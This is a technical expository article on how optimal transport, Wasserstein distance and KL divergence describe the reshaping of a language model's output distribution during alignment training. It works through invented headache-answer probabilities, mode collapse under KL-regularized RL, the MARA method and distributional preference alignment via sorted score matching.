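# Optimal transport and AI alignment: what reshaping a model's output distribution preserves and what it can lose

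## Output distributions, couplings and transport costs

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the least total cost. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in the twentieth century while working on economic planning. It is now also used in statistics, biology, computer graphics and machine learning. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) lists aligning language models with human preferences among the applications of optimal transport.

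AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and alignment training changes those probabilities. Optimal transport provides a way to describe and measure this change.

### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible replies, called its output distribution. Because each reply is drawn from this distribution, two users who send the same prompt may receive quite different replies.

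Alignment training starts from an existing model, the reference model, and adjusts its parameters so that people like its answers better. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, which gives the reference model. They then train a second model, the reward model, on human preference data to score answers. Finally, they train the language model to maximize its average score minus β times a measure of its distance from the reference model, where β sets how heavily the distance counts.

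The distribution that a training step aims at, stated or implied, is its target distribution. For such a procedure with the usual distance, the best possible result is an exponential tilt, which is the reference distribution reweighted in favour of high-scoring answers. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) defines its target without a reward. Given some preferred and some rejected answers, the model's distribution of answers to each prompt should match that of the preferred ones. The paper cautions that the preferred distribution reflects whoever annotated the data, not a preference that all people share.

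Suppose a user asks what to do about a headache, and the reference model has four possible answers. It recommends a painkiller and rest with probability 0.60, and water and rest with probability 0.28. With probability 0.02 it warns that the headache may be an emergency and tells the user to go to hospital, and with probability 0.10 it recommends an overdose of painkillers. These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of wordings, but using four answers lets us do the arithmetic by hand.

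The developers want to remove the overdose advice. Probabilities must add up to 1, so its 0.10 has to move to other answers. Suppose the target distribution is 0.65 for the painkiller, 0.30 for water, 0.05 for the hospital and 0 for the overdose.

### Maps and couplings

Writers on optimal transport call probability "mass" and picture it as sand. The work of reshaping one pile into another depends on how much sand moves and how far. Monge looked for a transport map, a rule that sends each old output to exactly one new output. If the map sends several old outputs to the same new output, their masses add up.

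Often no such rule exists. To give the hospital answer a probability of 0.05, a map would have to send it old answers whose probabilities sum to 0.05, and no combination of 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and 0.10 does. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which all the mass starts at one point and the target puts half at each of two points. No map can do this because a map cannot split the mass at a single point.

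Kantorovich allowed the probability of one old output to be split among several new outputs. A coupling, also called a transport plan, is a table that records how much probability moves from each old output to each new one. No entry may be negative, each row must add up to the probability of its old output, and each column must add up to the probability of its new output. Here is a coupling for the headache example, with old answers in the rows and new answers in the columns.

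| | Painkiller | Water | Hospital | Overdose | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Water | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Overdose | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.10 |
| New total | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The probability on the three sensible answers stays where it is, and the probability on the overdose advice is split three ways. Many other tables have the same row and column totals. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) points out that one of them, the product coupling, always exists. It multiplies each old probability by each new one, which treats the new answer as independent of the old.

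Choosing among couplings requires a ground cost, a number for each pair of outputs that sets how bad it is to replace one by the other. The mathematics does not supply it. Suppose that someone compares the wording of the four answers and arrives at these costs:

- 0 for leaving an answer as it is;
- 1 between the painkiller answer and the water answer;
- 1 between the painkiller answer and the overdose advice, since both texts tell the reader to take pills;
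- 2 between the water answer and the overdose advice;
- 3 between the hospital answer and any of the others.

These costs depend on the wording of the text and not on how dangerous it is, so sensible advice and lethal advice are close together under them. The arithmetic below has the same problem.

The cost of a coupling is the sum of mass times ground cost over all its entries. For the table above, it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.18. In another coupling with the same totals, all of the overdose advice becomes the painkiller answer, while a mass of 0.02 moves from the old painkiller answer to the water answer and 0.03 moves to the hospital answer. The cost is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.21. The product coupling has a cost of 0.69 because it changes answers that could have stayed the same. All three couplings give the new model the same output probabilities and differ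 only in how much of each old answer becomes each new one.

No coupling costs less than 0.18 here. Only the overdose advice loses probability, and under these ground costs a detour through a third answer is never cheaper than the direct route. That minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions:

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings π of P and Q, of Σ π(x, y) · c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the ground cost of replacing x by y. If the ground cost is itself a distance (symmetric, zero only between identical outputs, and never larger than the cost of a detour), then W is a distance too. Mathematicians write it W₁ in that case. A common variant, W₂, squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which makes a few long moves expensive compared with many short ones.

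Finding the minimum is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Peyré proves that, with n old and m new outputs of positive probability, some minimum-cost coupling has at most n + m − 1 non-zero entries. In the headache example, this limit is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, and the table has six non-zero entries. Such a coupling is sparse, so most old outputs have only one or a few destinations. Entropic regularization adds a term that makes large problems fast to solve, but the resulting coupling is no longer sparse.

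### Three measures of difference

Alignment work more often uses two other measures of how far apart two distributions are, and neither involves a ground cost.

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the headache example, the probability that the model gives overdose advice falls from 0.10 to 0, and no event's probability changes by more, so the total variation is 0.10. For a finite list of outputs, total variation equals half the sum of the absolute changes in each output's probability.

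KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, works with ratios of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The order of the two distributions matters in KL divergence. If P gives any probability to an output that Q never produces, the divergence is infinite. RLHF puts the new model first and the reference model second. In that order, the KL divergence between the headache target and the reference is 0.119 (with natural logarithms). In the opposite order it is infinite, because the reference model gives probability 0.10 to an answer that the target never produces.

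An example from Na and colleagues shows that KL divergence and total variation ignore how similar words are in meaning. A model must name what is in a picture of a small cat, using a vocabulary of "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". The reference model puts most of its probability on "cat", while one new model favours "kitten" and another favours "table". The change to "kitten" is intuitively smaller. Yet the KL divergence from the reference is infinite for both new models, because in each comparison one distribution gives zero probability to a word that the other can produce. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that stays finite, is the same for both. So is total variation, which equals 1 in both cases if all three models put all their probability on their favoured word. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the "kitten" model than for the "table" model.

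KL and total variation compare each word's probability under one distribution with its probability under the other, without accounting for how words relate to each other. The Wasserstein distance from all-"cat" to all-"kitten", by contrast, is the ground cost between those two words. The example therefore works only because Na and colleagues assume a low cost for replacing "cat" with "kitten". If replacing any word with a different one has a cost of 1, the advantage disappears, because the transport cost then equals the total variation, as Peyré proves (his norm is twice the quantity defined here, so his formula has a factor of one half). In *PLOT*, a method for training on preference data, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe this 0/1 cost as the default and replace it with one computed from the model's token vectors.

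The three measures disagree in the headache example. The table below lists five ways to eliminate the overdose advice. Each row gives the new probabilities of the painkiller, water and hospital answers, followed by the distance from the reference model.

| Where the 0.10 goes | New probabilities | Total variation | KL(new‖reference) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To all three, in proportion | 0.667, 0.311, 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.136 |
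| All to the painkiller | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.10 |
| All to water | 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.20 |
| The target used above | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| All to the hospital | 0.60, 0.28, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.30 |

Total variation is the same in every row because each change moves 0.10 of the probability. KL is largest in the last row, but only because the hospital answer was rare and its probability rises sixfold. It would be just as large if that answer were a paraphrase of the painkiller answer. The Wasserstein distance is also largest there, because the assumed ground cost to the hospital answer is 3. The two measures rank the two rows above it differently, since the all-water distribution is closer to the reference than the target is under KL but farther away under Wasserstein.

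Peyré shows that, on a finite set of outputs with a distance as ground cost, the Wasserstein distance lies between the total variation times the smallest non-zero cost and the total variation times the largest. For this table the bounds are 0.10 and 0.30, and the Wasserstein column reaches both. When all the costs are nearly equal, transport therefore adds almost no information beyond total variation.

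### Reweighting and moving

The first two rows of that table correspond to two different things that developers might do.

The developers might put a filter behind the reference model that discards any overdose advice and makes the model draw again. The three remaining answers then each become more likely by the same factor, 1/0.9, so their relative proportions stay the same. This is reweighting, which changes the probabilities of answers without turning any answer into another. Or the developers might add an editor that rewrites each piece of overdose advice as the nearest acceptable answer, which under the assumed costs is the painkiller answer. This is moving, which shifts probability mass from one output to another, and the result depends on which outputs count as near. If the costs put overdose advice closest to the hospital warning instead, the editor would rewrite all of it as that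 warning.

Of all distributions without overdose advice, the filter produces the one closest to the reference in KL divergence, and the editor produces the one closest in Wasserstein distance. A developer's choice of distance penalty therefore favors one of these two results.

Geometers also distinguish reweighting from transport. They measure reweighting with the Fisher–Rao distance, whose square is the integral of (√P − √Q)² and doesn't depend on how far apart two outputs lie. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes this geometry as the spontaneous creation and destruction of mass, and notes that what some authors call "teleportation" is only reweighting. In the geometry of transport, mass is conserved and travels, so whatever leaves one region must pass into the next. *An Interpolating Distance between Optimal Transport and Fisher-Rao* (2015) combines the two by adding a source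 term to the conservation equation, with a penalty for using it. Mass can then either travel or vanish in one place and appear in another, whichever adds less to the distance.

Two distributions alone do not show whether a method reweighted answers or moved them. The filter rewrote nothing, but its output distribution still has an optimal coupling with the reference, with a transport cost of 0.136. The distinction depends on what a method does and what it penalizes. Reweighting multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, while a move can give it positive probability.

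### What alignment methods transport

The arithmetic of couplings does not depend on what the points are, and methods called "alignment by transport" apply it to four quite different objects.

- Reward scores are single numbers, so a method can compare the scores of two sets of answers by sorting both and matching equal ranks, which Peyré shows to be the cheapest coupling on a line for the usual costs.
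- Next-token probabilities are what Na and colleagues and the *PLOT* method compare, with a coupling between two distributions over the vocabulary at a given step of the answer.
- Internal activations are the vectors that a network computes on the way to an answer, and a transport map can shift them from the region typical of one behaviour towards the region typical of another.
- Whole outputs such as images are the points in generators that, in the account of Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, carry probability from simple random noise to the distribution of the data.

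A result about one of these objects may not hold for another. For example, two models can have the same distribution of reward scores but give entirely different answers, and a small change in next-token probabilities can change all the text that follows.

Whatever a method transports, someone judging it needs to check whether it preserves meaning, diversity, and rare but important behaviours such as the hospital warning. It preserves meaning if the answers that gained probability do what the user needed. It preserves diversity if, for example, a model that used to suggest both painkillers and water still suggests both.

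A small distance doesn't settle any of these. Suppose training deletes the hospital warning and moves its 0.02 probability to the painkiller answer, leaving the overdose advice unchanged. The Wasserstein cost is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, a third of the cost of reaching the target above. The total variation is 0.02, and the KL divergence from the reference is also about 0.02. All three measures are far smaller than they are for removing the overdose advice, but this change removes the only answer that helps a user whose headache is the start of a stroke.

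## Choosing the target distribution

Removing the overdose advice frees 0.10 of probability, and the developers have to decide where it goes. The hospital warning would have a probability of 0.022 under the filter described earlier, 0.02 under the editor, and 0.05 under the target in the coupling table. All three satisfy the rule "no overdose advice", so the rule does not determine which one to use.

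Developers can specify the target distribution explicitly and then train a model towards it. More often they specify an objective, such as a reward and a penalty, and the target is whatever distribution scores best on it. That target is only implied, and the developers may never have looked at it.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, work out the target distribution implied by each of the usual training stages. For pre-training, the target is the distribution of the training text. For fine-tuning on example answers, it is the distribution of those examples, and for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, it is the teacher model's distribution. Finding the target for reinforcement learning takes a short derivation.

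### The exponential tilt

Write π(y) for the new model's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and R(y) for the reward. In these symbols, the quantity that RLHF maximizes is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] ).

The product in square brackets does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum Z gives a proper distribution, the exponential tilt:

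G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is now −β KL(π‖G) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on the new model. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best new model is G.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. They built on Khalifa and colleagues (2021), who trained language models towards a predefined target. From this interpretation, Korbak and colleagues argued that the choice of target does not depend on the method of reaching it, and that alignment can fail because the target is wrong or because training does not reach it.

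Korbak and colleagues also showed that without the KL penalty, the target is the highest-scoring answer alone, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In the headache example, every user would get the painkiller answer. They credited the penalty with preventing this and with keeping the original model's fluency and diversity. How much diversity it keeps depends on β.

Suppose the reward model gives 1 to the painkiller answer, 0.9 to water, 0.9 to the hospital warning and 0 to the overdose advice. The tilt then has these values:

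| | Painkiller | Water | Hospital | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.661 | 0.279 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.845 | 0.145 | 0.010 | 0.000006 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁻²³ |

With β = 1, the model still recommends an overdose to one user in 25. With β = 0.02, that advice effectively disappears, but the hospital warning also falls from one reply in 50 to about one in 4,500, even though its reward is almost the highest. No value of β fixes this under these rewards. The warning's share peaks at 2.01% near β = 2.5, where the overdose advice still has 7% of the probability.

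A developer can also use the formula in reverse, to find rewards that make a chosen distribution optimal. Each reward is β log(target/reference) plus any constant shared by all answers. For the coupling table's target of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 at β = 0.1, this gives a reward of 1 for the painkiller answer, 0.999 for water and 1.084 for the hospital warning, with a very low reward for the overdose advice, so the warning has to score higher than the painkiller answer. Someone who rates each answer on its merits has no reason to produce these numbers, because they depend on how often the reference model gives each answer.

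### Why the target itself can lack diversity

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, asked whether the distribution that RLHF aims at is diverse in the first place. Their main tool compares two answers at a time. Z cancels in the comparison, which leaves

log( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β.

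If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, their probability ratio under the target depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor above 10⁴³. Reward models are noisy, so a gap of 0.1 may mean very little, but it is enough to almost rule out the lower-reward answer.

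If instead the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Water and the hospital warning both score 0.9, so water is 14 times as likely in every row of the table above, even where the penalty is weak. When developers train models on mathematics or code, a correct solution usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Correct solutions then have equal rewards, so an unusual one doesn't become more likely relative to a common one.

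When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one group of outputs a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group a reward of 1. Their formula predicted that the more likely group would change at β ≈ 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

A popular suggestion for preserving diversity is to reverse the order of the KL penalty, so that the reference model comes first. This "forward" KL grows very large when the new model neglects something that the reference model does, and textbooks therefore describe it as covering all the modes. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this penalty too:

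π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again get the same multiplier, as Huang and colleagues also prove. In the headache example at β = 0.02, the formula gives 0.945, 0.050, 0.0035 and 0.002. The hospital warning is now only about six times rarer than in the reference model instead of ninety, which is a real improvement. But water is still 14 times as likely as the warning, and one user in 500 gets the overdose advice.

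GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a task with two correct answers. The researchers prompted it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the reward did not depend on how evenly the model split its answers. They repeated the training with a range of β values and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured before training.

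The tilt explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a perfectly trained model would still produce some 2s unless they were already very rare. Any run that ended on 2 alone moved away from its target. Training must have removed some of the variety, which can happen even when the target contains both answers.

Huang and colleagues suggest that random sampling can make a model's answers less varied. With 0/1 rewards and no penalty, reinforcement learning in effect targets the current model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, so the target changes whenever the model does. An exact update would preserve the proportions among correct answers. A real update uses a finite sample, and if one correct answer happens to come up more often than expected, the model shifts towards it and the next round starts from there. For a model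 that repeatedly trains on its own samples, they prove that such random shifts reduce entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) on average, provided that entropy is concave along the updates. In one experiment they penalized every sampled answer equally, which should push probability away from common answers, but entropy still fell sharply. A weak penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model would do little to stop this drift.

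### A probability above zero

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) start from the same formula but seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They train one model to write subtly faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to keep the faults varied. In an appendix, they derive the tilt and note that because an exponential is always positive, the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

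This proof and the result of GX-Chen and colleagues are both correct. They differ only in the definition of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues say a distribution keeps its modes if all high-reward answers have a high probability, while Juneja and colleagues require only a probability above zero. At β = 0.02, the hospital warning has a probability of 0.0002, so it meets the weaker standard. The overdose advice also meets it, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻²³, though nobody would say that training had preserved that advice.

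Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the best answers as the penalty coefficient approaches zero. Their experiments set both the KL coefficient and the entropy coefficient to 0.01. At the optimum, a gap of 1 in expected reward between two answers then multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The guarantee that the other answers remain possible is therefore of no practical use to a user who will see only a handful of replies.

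Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the KL penalty stops a rare valid answer from becoming arbitrarily unlikely, but also stops it from becoming common. They trained a small network to find paths through a graph. Without the penalty, it reached perfect accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each pair of points. With the penalty, it kept a variety of paths but made more mistakes.

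### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the new reward

R(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

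Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. When the tilt uses this new reward, π_ref(y) cancels for good answers, so they all have the same probability.

With a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1, the headache rewards become 1 for the painkiller answer, 1.076 for water and 1.340 for the hospital warning. Each of these answers gets a third of the probability, and the overdose advice gets about 0.000003. MARA restores the warning, but the model now tells one in three users with an ordinary headache to go to hospital. Choosing an equal split is also a value judgment. Differences in reward above the threshold have no effect, so the result depends heavily on where the developer sets it.

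On the "1 or 2" task, the method worked as intended in many runs, which learned the format and produced both numbers with nearly equal probability. GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test on open-ended writing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real users, comparing MARA with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. They then drew ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model from the one used in training.

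| Model | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA has the best test reward and the most varied wording. It also has the highest counts of distinct kinds of answer, but the standard errors of these counts are about 0.25, so the usual-KL version's lead over the base model could be chance. MARA does less well on semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). All four trained models score at least 0.027 below the base model on this measure, and MARA does no better than the ordinary algorithms.

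MARA's design may explain this. It equalizes the probabilities of individual replies without information about which ones mean the same thing, so ten paraphrases of the painkiller answer count as ten good answers. At its optimum, a kind of advice with many acceptable wordings would therefore get more probability than a kind with few. In another test, on drug molecule design, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but broader measures of structural variety were about the same.

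### Targets from filters, demonstrations and surveys

A developer who can recognize bad answers but does not trust fine differences in reward can use a filter as the explicit target. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) do this for computer-checkable mathematical proofs written in the Lean language. Their target removes every incorrect proof and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as the filter did with the overdose advice. They prove that if rewards are only 0 or 1, the tilt approaches this target as β goes to zero. In the headache example, if all three acceptable answers earn a reward of 1, the tilt at small β matches the filter's result, and the hospital warning no longer vanishes.

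Kruszewski and colleagues aim to leave the ratios among correct answers unchanged, because they want to keep every solution the base model already had. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the unchanged ratios a defect. They disagree about how far to trust the base model's proportions. For proofs, there is little reason to think the route the base model uses most often is the best one for a new theorem, but keeping its rare routes at their old frequency is at least better than losing them.

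Fine-tuning on filtered samples aims at the same distribution. Developers draw answers from the reference model, discard the unacceptable ones and train on the rest. The training set has to be large enough to include rare answers. If the hospital warning makes up 2.2% of acceptable answers, a set of 100 acceptable answers will contain no warning about one time in nine.

When the target comes from demonstrations written by people, those people decide the distribution. In the path-finding setting of Wang and colleagues, the best possible fine-tuned model reproduces the frequencies in its training examples exactly, and where there are no examples, its output can be anything. If five in a hundred demonstrations for the headache prompt recommend the hospital, the target share is 0.05, though the people who wrote them may not have had that number in mind.

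*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) makes the probability of an outcome proportional to its reward. For the headache rewards, this would give probabilities of 0.357, 0.321, 0.321 and 0. Such a target needs a reward with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to all four rewards leaves the tilt unchanged, but under proportional sampling it raises the probability of the overdose advice from 0 to 15%. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only differences in reward between answers, so their zero is arbitrary. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also builds an explicit target from the rewards and trains a model to match it alongside the ordinary objective.

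For questions on which people disagree, the target could be the spread of opinion in a population. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how far RLHF is from this target. Reward models usually turn preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The tilt divides this gap by β and exponentiates it, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. If 80% of people prefer one answer, its odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the top of the typical range of 0.01 to 0.1, they become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The majority answer then gets 99.9999% of the probability if the reference model gave the two answers equal probability.

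Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem. It leaves the preference odds as they are, but the tilt still multiplies them by the reference model's own odds, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. Even with a perfect reward model, the tilted model then suggests coffee 79% of the time. The paper proves that replacing KL with any other f-divergence (a measure built on probability ratios) does not remove this bias.

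Both groups use entropy. If a model maximizes reward plus its own entropy, with no reference model, its best distribution is proportional to exp(R), which under the Bradley–Terry model matches the distribution of preferences exactly. But the reward model also scores gibberish, and an entropy bonus spreads probability there too. Xiao and colleagues therefore match preferences only among replies that the reference model finds sufficiently likely. On Llama-2-7B, their measure of the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with their method, which is still far from a match.

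Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model and give entropy a separate weight, α. Setting α to 1 makes the answer shares proportional to the preference shares, apart from the reference model's influence. They got the best results with an α between the ordinary setting and 1, because quality dropped when the distribution became too flat. They suggest that noisy preference data is one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data behind their experiments, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. Favouring the majority removes such errors, along with minority views.

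### Who decides the share of a minority answer

For the same four answers and rewards, the hospital warning has a probability of 0.0002 under a tilt at β = 0.02, 0.022 under a filter and 0.33 under MARA. The choice of β or a threshold therefore determines how often a minority answer appears, and in most projects an engineer makes this choice while tuning a training run for stability and average reward.

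If developers take the shares from data, the people who supplied the data determine those shares. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that most RLHF studies recruited raters only in the United States, or in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that raters often disagreed with one another and with the researchers. A model that matched these raters' preferences perfectly would represent a small and unusual population. Developers who want proportional shares therefore need to specify which population the shares should reflect.

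For some questions, the target distribution should not be based on any population's preferences. A survey can show how many people favour a higher minimum wage, and a model that describes the debate could reasonably reflect it. But a survey of which answers people like can't show how many headaches are emergencies. Medical evidence should determine how often a model tells users with headaches to go to hospital, and that frequency should change with the prompt. A user who reports a sudden, violent headache should get the warning almost every time.

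Even a well-chosen share can be the wrong kind of target. If the warning has a probability of 0.05, one user in 20 receives it, regardless of who needs it. A single reply that recommends rest and lists the signs of an emergency would serve all users better, so for a prompt like this one, the developers may do best to put most of the probability on such replies. Reweighting can do that only if the reference model already gives them some probability, and the ratio formula shows how large a reward they would need.

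## Comparing distributions of reward scores

Developers training a language model toward a chosen target can't compare the probabilities of every possible reply, because there are far too many to list. It is easier to give each answer a single number, its score, and compare the distributions of scores. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method based on this idea, called Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT). AOT uses answers that people preferred and answers that they rejected, and the goal is for the preferred answers to score higher as a group.

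### The score of an answer

AOT takes its score from direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO takes the reward formula of the exponential tilt, β log(target/reference) plus a constant for each prompt, and puts the model in training in place of the target. Leaving out β and the constant, an answer y to a prompt x has the score

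s(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The score measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so every score is 0 before training starts. If the hospital warning rises from 0.02 to 0.05, its score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the overdose advice falls from 0.10 to 0.01, its score is log 0.1, or about −2.30.

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−βd)) over these pairs, where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This loss shrinks as d grows, so training pushes each preferred answer's score above that of the rejected answer in the same pair.

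### From pairs to quantiles

In its unpaired version, AOT puts the scores of all preferred answers into one distribution, U, and the scores of all rejected answers into another, V, whatever prompts they belong to. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance of U over V:

Q_U(t) ≥ Q_V(t) for every t between 0 and 1.

Here Q(t) is the t-quantile of the scores, so Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.1) is the cutoff for the lowest tenth. Dominance means that Q(t) is higher for the preferred answers at every t.

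Training needs a quantity that it can reduce step by step. Melnyk and colleagues therefore apply a penalty h to the gap at each quantile and average the result:

∫₀¹ h( Q_U(t) − Q_V(t) ) dt.

They consider several penalties:

- A penalty of 1 for each violated quantile and 0 otherwise measures how widespread the violations are, but it has no slope for training to follow.
- A penalty equal to the size of each violation gives the Wasserstein distance from U to the nearest distribution that dominates V.
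- Squaring the violations weakens the pressure as they shrink, so small violations can persist at many quantiles.
- The logistic penalty, log(1 + exp(−βd)), is the function that DPO uses. It keeps pushing the quantiles apart after dominance holds, and it worked best in the experiments.

The connection with transport comes from a theorem in Filippo Santambrogio's 2015 textbook. If h is convex, the integral equals the minimum, over all couplings of U and V, of the average of h(u − v). This is a transport cost with h(u − v) as the ground cost. It is not a distance, since it is low when the preferred score is above the rejected one and high when it is below. The theorem also identifies a cheapest coupling, which matches equal ranks. No solver is necessary, and one training step looks like this:

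1. Draw a batch of preferred answers and an equal number of rejected ones.
2. Compute the score of each answer under the current model.
3. Sort each list of scores.
4. Match the lowest preferred score with the lowest rejected score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, and average the penalty over the matches.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce that average, with the matching held fixed, and start again with a new batch.

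Because the matching ignores prompts, AOT can learn from data with only one rated answer per prompt, which DPO cannot use directly.

### A batch of three

Suppose a batch contains three prompts with the following scores.

| Prompt | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

Sorting the two lists separately gives different gaps.

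| Rank | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Highest | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

After each set of scores is sorted, the preferred answers score higher than the rejected ones at every rank, so dominance holds. But in the original pairs, the rejected answer scores higher for two out of three prompts.

Suppose prompt B comes from a parent whose child has swallowed detergent. The preferred answer is to call a poison centre, and the rejected answer is to make the child vomit. Training has made the preferred answer less likely and left the dangerous one as likely as before. The sorted comparison does not detect this because it matches the preferred answer for B with the rejected answer for prompt C, a prompt that may be about tax forms.

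A safety rule often requires the safe answer to score higher than the dangerous one for every prompt. If it does, the distribution of safe scores dominates the distribution of dangerous scores. But dominance doesn't guarantee that the rule holds, because it requires only that the answers can be matched one-to-one, possibly across prompts, so that no safe answer scores lower than its match. Testing the rule therefore requires comparing the two answers to each prompt.

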